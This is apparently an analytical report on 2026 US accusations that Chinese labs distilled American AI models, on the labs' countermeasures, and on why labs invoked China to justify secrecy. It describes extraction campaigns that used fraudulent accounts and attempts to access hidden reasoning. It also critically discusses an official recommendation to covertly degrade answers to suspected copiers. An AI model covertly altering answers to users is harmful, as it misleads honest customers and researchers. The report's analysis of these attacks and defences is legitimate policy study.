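According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Kratsios made the commercial objection that cheap copies could undermine the American market. He also warned that copiers could strip out security measures and undo the mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". The warning about security measures is about misuse, but the one about neutrality has more to do with the administration's politics than with anything the labs had said about distillation.

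He conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The headline shows how much the language had changed, since a company that breaks a supplier's terms by training on answers it requested has not committed espionage in the usual sense.

The memo had little immediate force. It told departments to share intelligence with labs, help them strengthen their defences and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable, but it announced no sanctions, according to The Next Web. Lawfare called it "governmental fist-shaking" and doubted that it would frighten Chinese labs. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, called for specific accountability mechanisms and a further policy on the link between distillation and advanced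 chips. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that, the day before the memo appeared, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them.

TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’* reports that the State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, the same three companies Anthropic had named in February. The government may have had its own intelligence on them, but it may also have been passing on what the labs had told it, so the cable does not clearly provide independent confirmation.

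While accusing China of stealing AI secrets, the United States was also seeking economic concessions from it. The memo came weeks before President Trump was due in Beijing to seek them, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June he signed a memorandum that told the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft.

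### The September advisory and its dates

On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accused six companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, a stronger claim than Anthropic's in February that Chinese progress depended on distillation "in significant part".

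For DeepSeek, the agencies listed 12 American models and nine kinds of skill, but no accounts or quantities. Outsiders can check only the dates. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled all 12 models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released the first V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the 12 models existed.

Later versions could explain part of this, because DeepSeek kept updating both models under much the same names. It released a new V3 in March 2025, a new R1 in May, V3.1 in August, and V3.2 late in the year.

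| American models on the DeepSeek list | Released | First DeepSeek version they could realistically have helped to train |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | The original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, two Gemini 2.5 previews | February to April 2025 | The R1 update of May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2 |

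The other two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", are not names of OpenAI products. The agencies probably meant small versions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1.

The updates account for the models released in the first half of 2025. They cannot account for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, because DeepSeek could not have queried these by mid-2025 unless somebody gave it access before their release. If "V3" includes V3.2, the list of models makes sense but the end date is wrong by several months. The agencies may have misdated the campaign or merged the records of several campaigns. Neither mistake would clear DeepSeek, but the agencies made an error in the only part of the charge that a reader can test, which is a reason to be less confident about the rest.

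The list is also weaker evidence than it seems in the old dispute over how DeepSeek built R1. Of the models listed, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a small model were available before R1 came out, and none of them wrote long reasoning traces like those of OpenAI's o1, which is not on the list. The nine skills include legal work, question answering, assistant skills and several kinds of writing, but not mathematics, where R1 had impressed people most.

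If the list is complete, it fits the view that DeepSeek used outputs from American models for general skills and learned to reason mostly through its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's denials in Nature do not rule this out, because they did not cover all of its training data. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek's campaign targeted reasoning, but they did not say which model's reasoning it obtained in time for the first R1.

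The entry on Moonshot is odd too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which Moonshot could use without getting past any restriction because OpenAI had published the weights. The agencies' most important claim is that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was new in June 2026, and Anthropic had to turn it off for part of that month. Moonshot unveiled K3 in July, so it could have used such data only late in K3's training. Developers usually use distilled data at that stage, so the claim is possible, but the data would not explain the model's basic abilities. Moonshot told Chinese media that K3's gains came from changes to its architecture, according to VOA.

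*OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own charge against Moonshot on 30 September. According to VOA, OpenAI claimed to have stopped an attempt to access its models' hidden reasoning, but tied only some of the activity to people connected with Moonshot.

### China's denial and counter-charge

The Chinese embassy had already called the April memo's claims "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 9 September China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and accused the United States of "anxiety and double standards", according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry said American companies distil models too, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows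 countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the ministry also accused America of wanting a monopoly over computing power.

The ministry is right that distillation is common. Anthropic wrote in February that frontier labs routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. But a lab needs no one's permission to distil its own model, and the ministry's argument does not address the allegation that Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts to copy other companies' models. Fortune (2026) asked where theft ends and standard industry practice begins, which was not clearly settled in law. The conduct Anthropic described in February breached its terms of service and regional restrictions.

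Chinese researchers have also described some of this work openly. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In November 2024, two months after OpenAI launched o1 with its raw reasoning traces hidden, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 of o1's answers to help train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages.

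These papers are the strongest public evidence that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, because the developers wrote them. But they describe thousands of examples, while Anthropic alleges millions of exchanges. The developers also published their methods, so they evidently did not think they were taking part in a secret campaign.

The documents only partly support the claim about the Chinese government. In January 2026 eight agencies encouraged distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, but they did not tell companies to distil American models. Reuters learned that Chinese developers had recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins. Beijing must therefore know about the problem by now, but this does not show that it is directing the collection.

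Chinese officials were more flexible in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, according to a US official, they defended distillation as a standard technique but were open to acting against conduct that amounted to theft. They made no firm commitment. A US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for China's progress. Two people who knew Chinese developers' work told Reuters that distillation was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

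Writers at Fudan University in Shanghai saw the charge as a new round of technology controls that reflected American unease about Chinese open-source models. The charge can be true even if it also serves to restrict technology.

### Advice to give suspected copiers less

In the advisory, the three agencies recommended that labs "subtly alter" their responses to suspected copiers so that the copiers gain less. They also recommended that labs look for unusual accounts and share what they find. The advice was not binding, but it went further than the 2025 AI Action Plan, which had not asked labs to disclose less. Labs could now cite the government's recommendation when they withheld or changed part of a model's output.

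In February Anthropic was already developing measures to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". In October it reported in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. Zhou describes two of them, one that stops users from changing the earlier part of a conversation and another that isolates Claude models from one another. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic had also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

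If the figures are right, this is a great improvement on June, when CNAS (2026), a Washington national security think tank, judged the labs' defences insufficient. But Anthropic described its evidence as early, and it can measure only the copying it detects. If a copier passes as an ordinary customer, the statistics leave out that copying and the defences appear to have worked.

A large campaign could also still collect enough data after such a cut. Alibaba's reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, according to Anthropic. A 90% reduction would leave about 300,000 a day, and at that rate it would take two days to match the 600,000 reasoning examples DeepSeek used for R1. After a 99% reduction, it would take 20 days. These estimates assume that exchanges would fall by the same percentage as the harvested data and that every exchange would produce a usable example, which favors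 the copier.

Some evidence from the Chinese side suggests that the defences work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November but fell behind. One person familiar with the matter, who had no obvious reason to exaggerate the American labs' success, said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the cause. Z.AI was still making progress, however, and released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week.

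In 2024 and 2025, hiding o1's traces delayed Chinese developers by about four months at most. Z.AI's difficulty suggests that newer defences can delay a company that relies on copying for longer, but the effect is hard to isolate because by 3 December Z.AI and Moonshot also faced a new chip rule. From 19 November, the US Commerce Department required licences for large amounts of computing power that overseas data centres provide to Chinese companies. The same person thought this rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the limits on distillation would mainly affect the later training of interim models in the near term, while the chip rule would greatly affect the large first stage of training for flagship models.

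### What honest users lose

Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told senators in April that AI companies have to balance preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Measures against distillation involve the same tradeoff, because each request from someone copying a model can look harmless on its own. Anthropic wrote that it looks for very large numbers of repetitive prompts aimed at a narrow set of skills, but a university group running a benchmark also sends prompts like these.

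The Straits Times reports that Anthropic puts its system's false-positive rate below 0.1%. Even so, many of the accounts it flags could be innocent if copiers are rare. Let d be the share of accounts that belong to copiers, s the share of copiers the system catches, and f the share of honest accounts it flags by mistake. The proportion of flagged accounts that really belong to copiers is then

ds / (ds + (1 − d)f)

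A low error rate alone does not show that a system for detecting copiers harms few honest customers. Suppose the system catches 95% of copiers' accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest ones. If 1 account in 100 belongs to a copier, 9% of the flagged accounts belong to honest customers. If only 1 in 10,000 does, 91% do. These figures are hypothetical, and a lab can improve the result by combining several signals before it acts.

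A flagged customer whose account is closed knows it and can complain, but one who receives a subtly altered answer may not notice and may rely on it for a contract or a piece of software. The agencies did not specify in that recommendation whether the altered answer should still be correct. A lab could make its outputs less useful to someone copying its model by leaving out the reasoning and keeping the conclusion sound, which would do much less damage than introducing errors.

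Secret alterations would be worst for outside researchers. A group that sends a model 10,000 test questions to measure its accuracy or safety could unknowingly measure the defence instead and publish a wrong result. Critics of GPT-4's secrecy complained in 2023 that they could not check OpenAI's claims without the training data. If answers were secretly altered, they could not be sure of the model's behaviour either, which was the main thing OpenAI had left them to study.

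Some of the burden falls on American academics. In February Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts and security research programmes, because copiers had often used these to get access. Its 2025 ban on Chinese-owned customers had spared American universities. The newer measures are harder to target because a lab cannot always tell who is behind a request.

### Misuse as a reason for withholding

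Anthropic mainly explains its defences with a version of the misuse rationale. In October it wrote that illicit distillation lets developers copy frontier capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards". In February it had opened with the same argument, warning that copies could help people develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that publishing a copy's weights would spread the danger further. It then argued that distillation undermines export controls and America's lead.

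The October statement counts as a reason for secrecy under this report's test, because Anthropic was explaining why it restricts access to Claude's reasoning. OpenAI had not cited misuse when it hid o1's traces in 2024, but two years later Anthropic defended a similar restriction by pointing to what third parties might do with a copy.

This argument also combines the rationales more closely than before. In February, Anthropic's list of people who might misuse a copy included authoritarian governments, which could use it for cyberattacks, disinformation and mass surveillance. Anthropic can therefore object to a Chinese lab that catches up by distillation as a competitor, a strategic rival and a source of unsafe models, without ranking these concerns. The term "misuse" has also become broader. Anthropic's September threat report, "Detecting and countering misuse of AI", described the distillation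 campaigns, although a company that copies Claude's programming skill to sell a cheaper product is not harming anyone in the way a terrorist would.

The misuse argument has some support. Infobae reports that Zhipu first tried to copy the cyber capabilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but gave up because Fable's defences were too strong. A copy of those capabilities without safeguards would worry even people with no financial stake in Anthropic.

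But in February Anthropic listed mostly programming, tool use and reasoning as the copiers' targets, and it did not accuse any of them of collecting knowledge about weapons. These skills can help an attacker, though they are also what customers pay for. If a Chinese lab copied them and then added excellent safeguards, the misuse argument would be much weaker, but the lab would still have broken Anthropic's terms, which forbid customers to train competing models without permission. Anthropic would presumably still want to stop the lab, so misuse cannot be its only reason for objecting.

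Anthropic's claim about export controls also has a weak point. It wrote that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so restricting chips also limits copying. A copier does need chips to train the student model, but Claude's answers come from computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners run, so that part of the work happens on American hardware.

Misuse was more clearly the reason for OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September OpenAI named Astra its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, and said only a small group of testers would get its full cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme called Daybreak. As with GPT-2 in 2019, it was letting selected people use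 what it withheld from the public.

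## Whether the labs changed their reasons or their audience

In 2026 the labs were again citing misuse, the reason OpenAI had given for withholding GPT-2 in 2019. In between, they had cited business rivals, racing, spies and the Chinese Communist Party. There are three plausible explanations for why China had become so prominent among these reasons by 2025:

- The threat from China grew, and the labs' reasons changed with it.
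- The audience changed when Donald Trump took office in January 2025, and the labs changed their words to suit it.
- Commerce drove the secrecy throughout, and national security gave it a more acceptable name.

A company can face a growing threat, mention it mainly to people who care about it, and profit from doing so, all at the same time.

### The case for each explanation

Secrets help a competitor most when it is nearly able to use them, and Chinese labs were further behind in 2023 than in 2025. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4, but DeepSeek released R1 four months after o1. Abiri (2025) writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) attributes China's rise to a national effort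 that includes state industrial policy, so a lab that feared a Chinese company had some reason to fear the Chinese state too. American chip controls also made secrecy more important, because a lab that cannot buy more chips gains more from a stolen method. If all this is right, the labs should have changed their reasons between 2023 and 2025.

The labs could have changed their stated reasons to suit a new audience without lying, since people often choose which of their true reasons to give according to who is listening. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) analysed the language of 25 American texts on AI and found that Biden's executive order was mostly about risk and regulation. The Trump administration asked for dominance instead. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described the opportunity in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington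 an AI race*: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done."

However, Washington was already receptive to arguments about China before Trump returned. Transformer cites Axios reporters who found that their background conversations about AI with Biden's senior officials always came back to China. Some of these officials later joined the labs. According to the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, had coordinated Biden's strategy for technology competition with China. The audience explanation is therefore more plausible if officials changed what they wanted to hear in public.

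The commercial explanation starts in early 2023, when Sutskever and, reportedly, Google's Jeff Dean gave competition as the main reason for secrecy. Competition has become fiercer since. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China brings American AI companies government patronage and protects them from regulation, because it makes calls for accountability look like attacks on the national interest. A company that benefits in this way has no reason to keep saying that it is hiding things from competitors.

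Altman may have seen the appeal of this argument early. According to a New Yorker report that Transformer repeats, he warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public funding to compete. One official concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch", which also supports the audience explanation. The next year, OpenAI warned against a race in its public charter.

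### Securitization theory, applied to OpenAI

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out a theory of how an issue becomes a security matter. A speaker presents something as an existential threat to a thing people value, and argues that the threat is urgent enough to justify extraordinary measures that break the normal rules. They call this attempt a securitizing move. It succeeds if an audience accepts the measures.

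OpenAI's submission to the White House in March 2025 has all the parts:

- The speaker was Chris Lehane, for OpenAI.
- The threat was AI built under the CCP, which he said was determined to overtake America by 2030.
- What needed protection, which the theory calls the referent object, was American-led AI and the democratic principles it supposedly rests on.
- The measures included federal protection from state AI laws and a legal right to train on copyrighted work.
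- The audience was the administration.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells distinguish talk of threats, which names an enemy and justifies exceptional measures, from talk of risks, which describes conditions that might cause harm and justifies precautions. In its 2023 comment to the Commerce Department, OpenAI talked of risks, naming no enemy and supporting licences and safety assessments. By 2025 it was talking of threats, with an enemy and a deadline. Its focus had also changed from humanity as a whole, in its 2018 charter, to the United States, in the later submission.

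The White House had already asked how to sustain American dominance when Lehane wrote, so OpenAI was repeating the administration's premise and adding a list of requests. This supports the explanation that the labs' audience changed. The administration accepted some of the measures, and its Action Plan discouraged state regulation of AI.

But the theory explains OpenAI's requests better than its secrecy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells list secrecy among the exceptional measures that talk of threats can justify, but this applies to a government that normally has to answer to the public. OpenAI needed permission to be exempt from state laws or to train on copyrighted books, but a private company can keep its methods secret without permission, and OpenAI had been doing so since 2023.

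The theory is more useful when applied to September 2026, when three federal agencies recommended that labs subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. A company would normally struggle to justify deliberately giving a paying customer a worse answer, but this is much easier to justify if the government has said that the customer may be part of a Chinese campaign.

Buzan and his co-authors deliberately left open whether a threat is real, because people can securitize real dangers as well as imaginary ones. The theory therefore cannot show whether OpenAI was sincere. It does give some reason to expect companies to adapt to the officials they address. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that American government bodies spoke of AI as a threat or as a risk depending partly on their mandates. Guo and Zhang similarly argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) that geopolitical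 rivalry alone cannot explain why American, European and Chinese rules differ, because each system's institutions define AI in their own way. Both studies are mainly about how governments and experts talk, so extending them to the labs is a reasonable guess.

Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that American executives address their warnings to US security officials and regulators, but that Chinese leaders can read them too.

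### Scholars on the race with China

Researchers were worried about talk of an AI race well before the labs' filings of 2025. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined the dangers of such rhetoric and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in a May 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*.

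He objected mainly to the American claim that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and means to turn it into lasting dominance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that this narrative "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", and adds that some of them probably believe it while others may be exaggerating on purpose. He did not dismiss the idea that AI could decide the balance of power. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as finding it plausible that a leader could at some point hold its advantage indefinitely.

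Some of the evidence comes from a Transformer article that draws on a forthcoming paper co-written by Ó hÉigeartaigh. China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, is mostly about using AI in industry and does not mention AGI. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a state project to build AGI would need to.

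This is good evidence about official plans, but companies' goals matter too. Transformer acknowledges that the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they are pursuing AGI, although with far less money than American labs. A government that is not racing today could also start later, and would benefit from whatever its companies had learned by then.

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the case for keeping secrets from China becomes weaker but does not disappear. A stolen method could help China build better factory robots or cyberweapons even if nobody in Beijing cares about superintelligence. But the case would lose its urgency. Aschenbrenner and Amodei both argued that a small lead could matter enormously because one country might soon gain a decisive advantage, and that worry is much less pressing if only one country is trying to build superintelligence.

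Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. He thinks the belief survives because companies prefer freedom to accountability and politicians prefer simple stories. According to Lawfare, a technology lobbyist and advertisers cited the race with China to support a moratorium on state AI laws. Transformer reported that a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed in 2024 that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

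These examples show that companies can gain from talking about China when they oppose a law. They are weaker evidence about secrecy, because no law required labs to publish their methods. If labs had a commercial motive for citing China to justify secrecy, the benefit was smaller: "we are protecting America" sounds better to staff and the public than "we are protecting our lead over Google".

### The charge of neo-mercantilism

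The Internet Governance Project, a group of academics who study internet policy, argued that OpenAI's March 2025 submission served the company's commercial interests. It called OpenAI's strategy "neo-mercantilist", meaning that it combines trade and economic development with an effort to increase state power. In its view, OpenAI wanted to become a national champion that the government would promote and protect from competition. The group took OpenAI's language about aligning the world with democratic values to mean "using our product".

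The group had three main complaints:

- OpenAI wanted fewer laws for itself and more for its competitor. It objected to some 780 state bills, but asked for a ban on Chinese-made models in the countries that US export rules trusted most.
- It blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which runs in China, and its model, which anyone can download and run elsewhere.
- It called DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, which the group said was false.

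The second complaint is correct. The third is harder to judge because OpenAI had not shown that the state controlled DeepSeek, and the group's post included no evidence against subsidies.

OpenAI can fairly reply to the first objection that someone who really believes a product serves a hostile government can consistently want to restrict it while opposing rules on domestic companies. The group also argued that no major breach of US national security attributed to China had ever relied on Chinese-owned apps or equipment. That answers the fear that DeepSeek will collect Americans' data, but not the fear that spies will steal an American lab's methods, which they can do without an app.

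A more general reply is that a company can profit from a true warning. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* criticises Anthropic for merging two claims, that advanced AI needs strong safety governance and that America should keep a decisive advantage over China. But it agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic misuse may be real and that democratic governments need a serious plan for securing model weights.

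The charge of neo-mercantilism is therefore convincing as a description of what OpenAI asked for, but much less convincing as proof of why it asked. The charge also fits well with OpenAI's later decision, in August 2025, to publish the weights of its gpt-oss models in the hope that "swing states" would build on American technology. A national champion would release some models for that purpose and keep its best one closed, as OpenAI did.

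### Four tests

The three explanations predict different things about when the labs would start talking about China, whether they would tell everyone the same thing, what they would be willing to give up, and how they would treat researchers at home.

| Test | If the threat grew | If the audience changed | If commerce drove secrecy | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | More talk of China after Chinese advances such as R1 | A jump after the November 2024 election | Secrecy starts with the market, before talk of China | Secrecy grew in early 2023, talk of China from 2024, with a jump by March 2025 |
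| Consistency | The same reason for every audience | China for officials, other reasons for everyone else | Competition for staff and investors | Mostly different reasons for different audiences, but also different reasons for the same officials |
| Costs | Spending and lost sales that only a fear of China justifies | Few costs | Only costs that also protect the business | Anthropic gave up Chinese-owned customers; most other measures also made business sense |
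| Researchers at home | Trusted Americans keep access | No clear prediction | Americans lose access too | Google and OpenAI withheld methods from everyone; Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers spared American academics |

Timing is the least helpful test for the most emphatic documents, the filings of March 2025. Trump won the election on 5 November 2024 and took office on 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. The filings came after both the change of administration and R1's release, so their timing fits the threat and audience explanations equally well.

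The eleven weeks between the election and R1's release are more informative. On 21 January, MIT Technology Review (2025) wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun in recent months to promote the idea of beating China. It linked to a Reuters report of 13 January, in which OpenAI urged the government to help America stay ahead of China, and to a Wall Street Journal opinion article about how Trump could keep the country's advantage in AI. R1 came out too late to have prompted either of these. The election may have prompted them, but so may DeepSeek's V3 model, which had already impressed people in December.

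The election and R1, however, can at most have amplified talk of rivalry with China that had already begun. Altman's Washington Post article and Amodei's coalition plan both appeared before the election, and Meta had used Chinese competition to defend open weights in March 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) found what it calls "AI nationalism" in Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024, including a warning not to copy China's approach to regulation. OpenAI and Google had become more secretive even earlier, within months of ChatGPT's launch, and that timing best fits the commercial explanation.

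OpenAI's October 2025 filing doesn't fit well with either the threat explanation or a simple version of the audience explanation. The administration was the same and Chinese models had not become worse, but OpenAI no longer mentioned the CCP or theft. It wanted power plants, so it wrote about China's electricity. Its arguments seem to have depended more on what it was requesting than on the threat or who was president.

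The labs were inconsistent across audiences. In the summer and autumn of 2024, OpenAI spoke of authoritarian rivals to newspaper readers and of "competitive advantage" to developers. An Anthropic pitch deck, which Amadori and colleagues quote from TechCrunch, predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". In January 2025 Amodei wrote of a lead that could become a "durable advantage", which was the same idea presented to different readers, with America instead of Anthropic as the winner. He may well have believed both claims.

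Fortune (2026) similarly complains that Anthropic stresses safety at home while Amodei encourages an arms race abroad. This is less damaging than it sounds, because Amodei argued openly that a lead over China would allow more time for safety work. The Cairo Review makes nearly the opposite objection, that Anthropic connects safety and rivalry with China too closely.

The audience did not fully determine what the labs said, either. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* compares their March 2025 replies to the White House. OpenAI concentrated on the CCP's power over DeepSeek, Anthropic on R1's answers about biological weapons, and Google did not mention DeepSeek at all. Heise's *OpenAI declares AI a "national security issue" and calls for US dominance* reports that Google asked for international cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum wrote to the same office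 and did not mention China. The Decoder notes that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discussed the threat that free models like R1 posed to their own businesses, an omission we would expect if the commercial explanation were right.

Private remarks are some evidence that the labs were sincere. Aschenbrenner's memo to OpenAI's board, the Harrises' interviews and Amodei's account of his private conversations all suggest that some people at the labs worried about foreign spies or China's progress before Trump's return. This supports the view that the labs' stated reasons changed partly in response to the threat and partly to suit their audience.

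The evidence that fear of China led the labs to spend or risk money is moderate for Anthropic, weak for OpenAI and missing for Google. Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese-owned companies reportedly put hundreds of millions of dollars at risk, and a lab that only wanted to please Washington could have published another essay instead. But the ban also made it harder for competitors to copy Claude, and the security standard Anthropic had adopted four months earlier did not require it to stop state programmes that specifically target it. OpenAI's closed projects and fingerprint scanners would have made sense even without Chinese competitors.

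The clearest evidence for the commercial explanation is how the labs treated American researchers. OpenAI did not share GPT-4's training methods or o1's raw reasoning traces with American universities, and Google DeepMind's embargo made them wait as long as everyone else.

A lab whose only worry was China could share its training methods with American academics under a contract that required its approval before they published. OpenAI gave GPT-2 to research partners on those terms in 2019. Without such a contract, a lab could reasonably object to this test, because academics publish what they learn and the information would eventually reach China. A lab that was worried about other American labs would be much more reluctant to share its methods even under contract, because academics often go on to work for those labs.
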